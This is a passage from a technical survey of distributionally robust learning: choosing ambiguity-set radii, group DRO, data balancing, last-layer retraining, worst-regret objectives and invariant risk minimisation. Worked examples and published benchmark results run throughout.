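The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the unknown distribution. The exponent is a more serious problem because, with ten features, halving the radius takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much data. For images, the formula is useless. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that certified radii can be far too cautious, but that a radius chosen by rule of thumb loses the guarantee.

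Later work avoids much of this problem, because a valid bound on the risk does not always require the ball to contain $P$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier results, that a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$ is enough for linear models. In an experiment in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026), three radii shrank at roughly this rate: the one cross-validation selected, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one at which the guarantee held in 95% of trials.

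Divergence balls can also give valid limits without containing $P$. For a small radius, the worst case over a KL ball is approximately the average loss plus $\sqrt{2r\,\text{Var}(\ell)}$. If a single model, fixed in advance, makes errors on 4% of 10,000 examples, a radius of 0.000135 adds about 0.3 percentage points and gives 4.3%, the usual upper 95% confidence limit for an error rate.

That radius is about 2,800 times smaller than the 0.38 needed to cover the change in patients' ages. The radius shrinks further as the sample grows, and DRO turns back into ERM. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees require a vanishing radius, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting. Cross-validation using only the old hospital's data has the same limitation, because it finds a radius that suits that hospital and provides no information about the next one.

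### A radius for distribution shift

The ball around $P$ can cover a change of conditions only if its radius stays fixed however much data the designers collect. The basic guarantee is then that if the new distribution $Q$ lies in the ball, the model's risk under $Q$ is at most its worst-case risk over the ball.

Designers can only compute the worst case around their sample, so they need to know that this value is close to the worst case around $P$. Birrell and Shen prove this for a fixed radius, assuming a bounded loss that does not change too fast as the input moves. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of $m$ examples, the probability that the two optimal worst-case values differ by more than $2D_m + \varepsilon$ in a given direction is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. $D_m$ measures the flexibility of the hypothesis class and, under suitable conditions, shrinks to zero. With 10,000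 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the probability is below 0.0004. More data therefore let designers estimate the worst case within the chosen radius more accurately, but don't show whether that radius is right.

Li and colleagues address the size directly. Their measure is the model's excess loss under the new distribution $Q$, meaning its risk there minus the lowest achievable. For a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, their bound for Wasserstein DRO amounts to

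$$L\cdot\max\{0,\; W(P,Q) - r\} \;+\; C(r) \;+\; \text{a remainder that does not depend on } r.$$

The corresponding bound for ERM has $L \cdot W(P,Q)$ and no $C(r)$. If the shift has size 0.3, a radius of 0.2 reduces the distance in the DRO bound to 0.1, but adds $C(r)$, a penalty for caution that grows with the radius. Beyond 0.3, a larger radius only increases $C(r)$, so a designer who knows the size of the shift should not choose a radius above it. Li and colleagues also give an example in which ERM's actual loss grows in proportion to the shift. But since they compare upper bounds, their result explains how DRO can beat ERM without proving that it will in a given case.

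Designers sometimes know the direction of a change better than its size, as when a retailer is sure that demand will rise but badly underestimates by how much. Li and colleagues examine robust satisficing for this case. The user sets a tolerable loss under the old conditions, and the method looks for the decision whose loss rises most slowly as conditions move away from them, so no radius is needed. In their theory and simulations, robust satisficing could do better than DRO when the direction of the shift was known but its size was seriously underestimated. DRO did better when only the size was known. They add that reliable learning is generally impossible when designers know nothing about the shift.

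### When DRO ranks classifiers as ERM does

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, by Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), proves a result that limits the use of divergence balls in classification: the classifier with the lower error rate under ordinary conditions also has the lower error rate in the worst case. Suppose the adversary may double the weight of any example. A classifier with a 10% error rate then has a worst-case error rate of 20%, and one with a 20% error rate has a worst-case rate of 40%.

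The same happens for every f-divergence. Under the zero-one loss, the adversary moves as much weight as the ball allows from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and that amount depends only on the original error rate. Hu and colleagues prove that if a classifier's worst-case risk is below 1, any other classifier has a higher worst-case risk exactly when it has a higher ordinary risk. If a classifier's worst-case risk is 1, every classifier with an equal or higher ordinary risk also has a worst-case risk of 1. The result holds for both the true distribution and a sample. The earlier formula for the CVaR of the zero-one loss is a special case.

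The theorem assumes zero-one loss and an adversary that can reweight every example separately. Designers usually train on a smoother loss, so Hu and colleagues also studied common substitutes such as cross-entropy. Under the strong assumptions of unlimited data and a hypothesis class containing every possible function, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For limited classes and finite samples, they show that when the model outputs a single score, a DRO solution is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to examples the model gets badly wrong. DRO may then choose a different classifier from plain ERM, but that classifier is still optimised for accuracy on the training distribution, and the steeper loss makes outliers and wrong labels more influential.

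In regression, the size of an error matters at test time as well as in training, so ERM and DRO can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 on every patient, and another has a loss of 0 on 90% of patients and 15 on the rest. The average losses are 2 and 1.5, so ERM selects the second model. If the adversary can double any patient's weight, the worst-case averages are 2 and 3, so DRO selects the first. The theorem does not cover Wasserstein balls either. An adversary that can move inputs may turn right answers into mistakes, so the worst case also depends on how close the correctly classified inputs are to the decision boundary.

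### Restricting the adversary to structured shifts

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict how the adversary can reweight the training examples. The designer sorts the examples into categories, for example by age, diagnosis or place of collection, and assumes that only the share of each category will change. The adversary must then give every example in a category the same weight.

Suppose a fifth of patients are over 65. Classifier A is wrong for half of them and right for everyone else, so its overall error rate is 10%. Classifier B is wrong for 12% of patients in both age groups. An adversary that can double the weight of any examples it chooses raises these rates to 20% and 24%, so A still has the lower error rate. If the adversary can only double the share of older patients, A's error rate is 20% and B's stays at 12%.

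For a moderate radius $r$ in the Pearson divergence, which uses $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, the worst case over such shifts is

$$R(h) + \sqrt{r}\cdot\text{SD}(h),$$

where $\text{SD}(h)$ is the standard deviation of the risk across categories, weighted by their size. Doubling the share of older patients gives a divergence of 0.25. Classifier A's standard deviation is 20 points, so the formula gives $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20\%$, as before. B's standard deviation is zero.

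Hu and colleagues compared ERM, ordinary KL-based DRO and the structured version on eight classification datasets, using linear models and 50 random train-test splits. Their categories were the class labels, so the adversary could make some classes more common. The table gives error rates in per cent for four of the datasets. "Worst" means the highest error rate over the permitted changes in class shares.

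| Dataset | ERM, ordinary | Structured DRO, ordinary | ERM, worst | Ordinary DRO, worst | Structured DRO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood | 22.4 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

The structured version had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets. Ordinary DRO managed this on only two. The gains can be expensive, as on the Blood dataset, where the ordinary error rate rose by 11 points, and on Satimage the structured version lost accuracy without any benefit. The test also favoured the structured method, because the shifts used for evaluation were exactly those it had trained against. A designer who chooses the wrong categories gets no such advantage. (Methods for known groups of patients develop this idea further.)

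### The charge of excessive pessimism

Categories make the worst case more realistic when the designer knows what may change. Without that knowledge, a ball large enough to contain a real change usually also contains many distributions that would never occur in a hospital, and guarding against them makes DRO less accurate. In linear regression, a large radius makes the norm penalty push all the weights towards zero, until the model's predictions stop depending on its inputs.

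Wang and colleagues reduce this effect using an earlier model, for instance one trained on a large national population. Their adversary may not change the inputs in any way that would alter the earlier model's predictions. The penalty then measures how far the new weights are from a multiple of the old ones instead of from zero, so extreme caution leads back to the earlier model. This is a clear improvement if the earlier model is sound, but the new model will share any blind spots it has, since the adversary cannot exploit them.

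Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute part of the problem to the Wasserstein ball limiting only total movement. Suppose sampling error amounts to a total movement of 0.1, spread evenly over ten regions of the data. The ball needs a radius of 0.1 to contain the true distribution, but the adversary can then concentrate all of that movement in the region where the model is weakest. A separate limit of 0.01 for each region prevents this. In simulations, their sets could produce better decisions than Wasserstein balls at the same confidence level. However, Papagoudis and Boskos set the limits by simulation and do not yet have an analytical guarantee for finite samples.

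### Ambiguity sets built with generative models

Another reply to the charge is to let a generative model decide which distributions are realistic. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, which learns to produce new examples by removing noise step by step. Their adversary changes the parameters $\theta$ of the diffusion model, which determine the distribution $P_\theta$ of the examples it generates:

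$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta}[\ell_h(z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the diffusion model's training loss on the real data, and $\varepsilon$ replaces the radius. The method first trains the diffusion model in the usual way. It then fine-tunes the model to generate examples on which the current predictor does badly, with a penalty that rises whenever $J$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Next, it generates a dataset, uses it to update the predictor, and repeats the cycle. Wen and Yang prove that the method approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

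The limit on $J$ also limits the KL divergence, but in the opposite direction from a KL ball. It bounds $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$, which is large when the generator fails to cover the real data and stays finite when it adds new inputs. If 90% of the generated images follow the old distribution and 10% look like images from a new scanner, this divergence is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$, while $D_{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P)$ is infinite. Replacing the new-scanner images with random static would also give 0.105, so the bound cannot guarantee realistic images. Any realism has to come from what the diffusion model has learned to produce.

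In the main experiment, a model was trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024 to forecast emissions from electricity generation. It was tested on 14 combinations of region and year, with regions including Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. A related method from the same group, *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026), predicts how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language-model service will have to read and write, so that the operator can reserve enough computing capacity. Its regret is the share of the best achievable net benefit that the operator loses.

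| Method | Forecast error, average | Forecast error, worst test set | Regret, average | Regret, worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the average loss | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 0.3625 | 0.6828 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 0.3345 | 0.6894 |
| KL-based DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 0.2612 | 0.5071 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 0.1635 | 0.3140 |

Compared with ordinary training, the generative set reduced the average forecast error by 63.7%, KL-based DRO by 36.1% and Wasserstein DRO by 24.0%. Part of the generative set's gain probably comes from the generated data. When Wen and Yang added examples from a diffusion model to the training set, with no adversary, the average error fell to 0.0271, lower than with either conventional form of DRO. In the capacity experiment, the generative method also reduced regret from 0.1298 to 0.0518 on a test set that had hardly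 shifted, so its gains cannot come only from handling shift better.

The evidence comes from one research group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) reported the same average errors for an earlier version of the method on the same forecasting task, so it is not separate confirmation. The Wasserstein baseline was an approximation for neural networks, and a more exact solution might do better.

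Choosing $\varepsilon$ is no easier than choosing a radius. Wen and colleagues found that regret in the capacity experiment was lowest when $\varepsilon$ was about 0.03 and rose on either side, but a hospital with no images from the new scanner could not make this comparison. Distances between datasets are also an imperfect guide. In the forecasting experiment, the model trained in the ordinary way had a larger error on Queensland's 2023 data, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.20 from the training data, than on its 2021 data, at 0.31.

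The generator also cannot produce every distribution the model might meet. Suppose it can produce one within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of any such distribution. In Wen and Yang's analysis, the search for the worst case then has an additional error of up to $\Gamma$ times the rate at which the loss changes with the input. A diffusion model trained only on the old scanner's images may be unable to produce anything close to the new scanner's, and nobody can measure $\Gamma$ before the new images arrive.

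## Learning from several known groups or environments

The structured method of Hu and colleagues lets only the shares of known categories change, within a chosen radius. Group DRO also lets only the shares change, but by any amount, so it needs no radius. A hospital can form the groups from its records, which usually show each patient's age and the scanner that took each image.

### Every mixture of the known groups

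Suppose the training data come from $G$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_G$. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of them, with weights $q_g$ that are at least zero and add up to 1. The objective is then

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g\,R_{P_g}(h) \;=\; \min_{h}\ \max_{g}\ R_{P_g}(h).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on the worst group, so group DRO minimises the highest group risk.

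In the earlier example, a model misdiagnosed 2% of patients under 65 and 10% of older patients. If patients in the same age group are alike everywhere, its error rate at any other hospital is at most 10%. The actual rate at the new hospital was 6.8%. The KL ball that covered the same change allowed up to 28.7%, so knowing what can change gives a much tighter limit. But the 10% limit does not apply to the new scanner's images, because no mixture of the old groups contains them.

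Groups can also expose a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose most X-rays with the intensive-care ward's logo show pneumonia and most without it do not. A model that only detects the logo is usually right, but it is wrong about patients with the logo who don't have pneumonia and patients without the logo who do. If designers make a separate group for each combination of logo and diagnosis, the logo rule has a 100% error rate in two of the four groups, and group DRO will avoid it if another rule has a lower error rate in its worst group.

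In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed groups in this way on three benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds have water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences.

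### Raising the weight of a badly served group

The training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it measures the current loss $\ell_g$ on some examples from the group and updates the weight:

$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\,\ell_g}}{\sum_{j} q_j\,e^{\eta\,\ell_j}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. The algorithm then updates the model on the weighted sum of the group losses.

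Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the second group's weight rises to 0.525 after one step. If the losses didn't change, it would reach 0.73 after ten steps. In practice, the extra weight improves the model on the second group, and the weights stop moving once the two losses are equal. If the second group's loss remains higher despite the extra weight, its weight keeps rising towards 1.

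Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that with gradual updates and a convex loss, the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

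Fixed group weights are hard to choose in advance. For convex losses, some fixed reweighting of the data always gives the group DRO solution the lowest average loss, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.

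### When the network fits every training example

Large networks can fit all their training data, which largely removes the difference between ERM and group DRO. If the loss on every training example is zero, the average loss and the highest group loss are both zero, so the model is optimal for both objectives. Changing the group weights leaves the loss at zero.

The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Standard training ran until the network fitted nearly every training example, while early stopping ended it sooner.

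| Training | Benchmark | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
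| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, the two methods tied on CelebA and nearly tied on MultiNLI. Group DRO was still 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, perhaps because the group weights had influenced the model before its losses reached zero.

A network that stops training early cannot fit every example, so the choice of objective affects which errors remain. ERM fitted the small groups poorly. On Waterbirds, its worst-group training accuracy was only 7.1%, against 74.2% for group DRO. A strong weight penalty had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image benchmarks.

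Comparing 86.0% with 6.7% overstates group DRO's advantage, because early stopping harmed ERM. In a separate comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the best penalty and stopping time for each method. Worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

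Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, much as SRM adds a term for complexity. With $C = 2$, the addition is 0.27 for the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

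Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, look for training methods under which a model behaves the same way on training and test data. If that holds, improving the worst group in training also improves it in use. They prove that differential privacy has this effect. For a privacy level $\varepsilon$, any property measured between 0 and 1 differs between training and test data by at most

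$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

in expectation. The limit is 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$, so only strict privacy gives a useful guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues also tried simply adding noise to the gradients. This gives no formal guarantee, but it produced results competitive with the best methods on five datasets.

### Balancing the data or retraining the last layer

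A simpler alternative to group DRO is to remove surplus examples until every group is the same size. On Waterbirds, that would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that this worked about as well as group DRO on three of four benchmarks. They tried 50 random settings for each method, ran each setting five times and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In the fourth benchmark, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

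| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other benchmarks, cutting the groups to equal size averaged 82.2% and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Cutting the groups to equal size was also about seven times faster.

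In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 47.8% in the 2019 experiments. A wider search for settings probably explains much of the difference. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. When they selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for training on equal-sized groups. A hospital that can label only a few hundred images by group should therefore start with its validation set.

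Developers could also use group labels to repair an existing network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

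Deep feature reweighting trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group and keeps the rest of the network unchanged. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression. The paper that introduced the method reports worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% for group DRO. Neither method is clearly better on accuracy, but deep feature reweighting needs group labels only for the small set.

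Retraining the last layer fails if the network never learned the right features or discarded them in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easily learned handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a harder photograph of a car or truck. Retraining the last layer could not fully recover the vehicle features if the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, but it nearly could if they matched in 99% of images. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant improvements on several benchmarks.

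Newer work still uses both methods for comparison. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls group DRO with early stopping the most competitive version of the method. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which aims to find the groups automatically, sorts its baselines by the labels they need. It lists group DRO among those that need group labels for training and last-layer retraining among those that need them only for validation.

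Without group labels, even measuring accuracy on the worst group is hard. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses accuracy on the worst class as a substitute. On data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, this measure could miss a complete failure on one group. Only 56 of the waterbirds, about 5%, are on land, so a model could misclassify all of these and still classify 95% of waterbirds correctly.

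### Choosing the groups

Designers decide which groups to protect. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two diagnoses give 2,048 possible combinations, many of which will contain no patients. If designers use a few broad groups instead, a group's average can hide poor results for a minority within it.

Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high when the groups are somewhat wrong. However, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that, across four datasets, some groupings improved worst-group accuracy under group DRO and resampling, while others reduced it and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. A designer who picks groups simply because their labels are available may therefore do harm.

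Benchmarks are also an unreliable guide to choosing a method. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another set of photographs. Across eleven benchmarks, eight different methods came first.

Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark should agree most with benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty. They estimate this difficulty by training one model with ERM and another with small groups weighted up, then comparing how well the two predict labels in the worst group. MultiNLI fails this test. It is also the only one of Idrissi and colleagues' four benchmarks where group DRO was clearly ahead, so that lead is weak evidence for other applications. Bell and colleagues advise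 designers to measure the same difficulty on their own data and follow the results of the most similar benchmark.

### Worst risk and worst regret

Group DRO keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss, even if no model could do much better there. The lowest risk achievable in a group, $R_Q^* = \min_h R_Q(h)$, can be high because of aleatoric uncertainty. A designer can subtract it and minimise the worst regret:

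$$\min_{h}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \big[R_Q(h) - R_Q^*\big]$$

This difference is one of two formulas that Varshney and Alemzadeh propose for safety reserves. It corresponds to a safety margin in engineering, which is the difference between the load a structure can bear and the load it was designed for. The other formula uses the ratio $R_Q(h)/R_Q^*$ and corresponds to a safety factor.

Suppose two models have the following error rates.

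| | Lowest achievable | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 31% | 33% |
| Group B | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| Worst risk | | 31% | 33% |
| Worst regret | | 20 points | 3 points |
| Worst ratio | | 5 | 1.4 |

Group DRO selects model 1, which makes two fewer errors per hundred patients than model 2 in group A but 18 more in group B. Model 2 is better on both regret and the ratio.

The two regret formulas can rank models differently. Suppose the lowest achievable errors in two groups are 30% and 1%. A model with errors of 36% and 1% has a worst difference of 6 percentage points and a worst ratio of 1.2, while a model with errors of 31% and 4% has a worst difference of 3 points and a worst ratio of 4. The ratio penalises the same excess error more heavily in groups where the lowest achievable error is close to zero.

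Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest a fairness rule that limits a protected group's risk to, say, 5/4 of everyone else's. If group A is protected, model 1 passes with a ratio of 31/25, or 1.24, and model 2 fails with a ratio of 4.7. Here the rule favours the model that is much worse for group B and hardly better for group A, because it depends only on the ratio between the groups' risks and not on how low either risk could have been.

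Regret is harder to calculate than risk because $R_Q^*$ is unknown. A hospital can estimate it by training a separate model on each group and using its test error, but if a better model exists, the true regret is higher than the estimate. The 30% for group A may also reflect missing information, such as a blood test, and regret doesn't measure how much that information would help. Regret therefore seems better suited to choosing between models than to deciding whether any is safe enough to use, since model 2 still misdiagnoses a third of group A.

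### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO protects against new mixtures of known groups. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) want models that also work on data outside those mixtures. They assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for relationships that are the same in all of them.

Their motivating example has a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and an effect $X_2$. One could think of $X_1$ as the amount of bacteria in a patient's lungs, $Y$ as the severity of the illness and $X_2$ as the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe in response:

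$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_3$$

The three $N$ terms are independent noise. $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between hospitals, and $N_3$ has variance 1. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best linear prediction of severity is $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$, and with $\sigma^2 = 20$ it is $0.05X_1 + 0.95X_2$. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on the dose. If a new hospital gives every patient the same dose, the ERM model fails. The rule $Y = X_1$ is less accurate at the old hospitals but works at the new one.

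Minimising the worst risk over the old hospitals does not solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the hospitals' risks. In this example, every such average favours the dose.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a final predictor $w$, which turns them into an answer. It requires the same $w$ to be optimal in every environment:

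$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

If $\Phi$ extracts only the dose, the best multiplier is 0.952 at the first hospital and 0.976 at the second, so no single $w$ satisfies the condition. If $\Phi$ extracts only the bacteria, the best multiplier is 1 at both hospitals.

Solving this exactly is difficult because each constraint contains another optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final predictor at $w = 1$ and adds a penalty:

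$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The derivative is zero when slightly scaling the model's output up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on invariance.

IRM has a causal motivation. Suppose environments can differ in anything except how the outcome depends, on average, on its direct causes. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor then has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all such environments exactly when it uses only those causes. For linear models, they prove that IRM finds relationships that hold in every environment if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. More inputs require more environments. In simulations with three environments, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately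 than ERM in all eight set-ups, usually by orders of magnitude.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also introduces Colored MNIST, a test with red and green handwritten digits. A rule based on the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM tends to learn the colour rule, whereas IRM is meant to detect that the rule's reliability varies between the training environments.

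### Why the penalty can miss the invariant rule

Data from a few hospitals may not vary enough to distinguish causes from other useful features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and $d_e$ other features do not. They show that with unlimited data from each environment, and inputs that depend linearly on these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on features whose relationship to the label changes. In this model, if hospitals differ in 100 such features, IRM needs data from at least 101 hospitals.

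The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly match the invariant one on the training environments and almost minimise the IRM penalty, yet behave like ERM's solution in sufficiently different environments. If the changing features reverse their relationship with the label in those environments, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. This does not prove that training will produce such a predictor, but the objective barely penalises it.

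In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a failure of IRM in a much simpler setting. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, one for shape and one for colour. When shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and colour disagrees 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, the practical version of IRM finds the same rule as the exact version. They then changed the disagreement rates to 10% for shape, and to 20% and 25% for colour. In the test environment, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. The table gives the squared losses.

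| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRM with a linear final predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment. The simplified version, which uses a linear final predictor, depends on colour even more than ERM does, because it tests only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss. Some predictors that use colour pass this test in both environments. IRMv1 has the same fault, and Kamath and colleagues show that even unlimited data from infinitely many training environments would not always correct it.

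All three predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence. This difference wouldn't matter to a hospital that flags patients above 50%, but it could lead to wrong decisions at a threshold of 4.8%. Kamath and colleagues also warn that IRM is extremely fragile when designers estimate the environments from samples. The drug-dose example suggests why, since IRM must distinguish a multiplier of 0.952 from one of 0.976.

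### Penalties on unequal risk

If a model relies on a feature that is more reliable in some environments than in others, its risk will usually vary between them. Krueger and colleagues therefore suggested in 2020 adding a penalty on the variance of the risks. Xie and colleagues used the square root of the variance, which gives

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(h) \;+\; s\cdot\text{SD}_e\big(R_e(h)\big),$$

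where $E$ is the number of environments and $s$ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Hu and colleagues' worst case over changes in the shares of known categories. For a moderate $s$, the penalty is thus another way to guard against a limited change in the mix.

A stronger penalty can favour a model that is worse for one group and better for neither. Model 2 in the regret example has errors of 33% in group A and 7% in group B, so with equally weighted groups its mean is 20% and its standard deviation is 13 points. At $s = 1$ its objective is 33%, the same as its worst-group risk. A model that errs on 33% of patients in each group has an objective of 33% at any $s$. For $s$ above 1, the penalty therefore favours this model over model 2, although it makes 26 more errors per hundred patients in group B and no fewer in group A. Risks may also differ between groups because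 aleatoric uncertainty differs, not because the model relies on a shortcut. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that their negative results for IRM extend to these alternatives.

Quantile risk minimisation treats environments as random draws, much as ERM treats patients. The designer chooses a probability $\alpha$, and the method looks for the model with the lowest level $t$ that its risk stays within in at least a share $\alpha$ of environments:

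$$\min_{h}\ \min\big\{t : \Pr_e\big(R_e(h)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}$$

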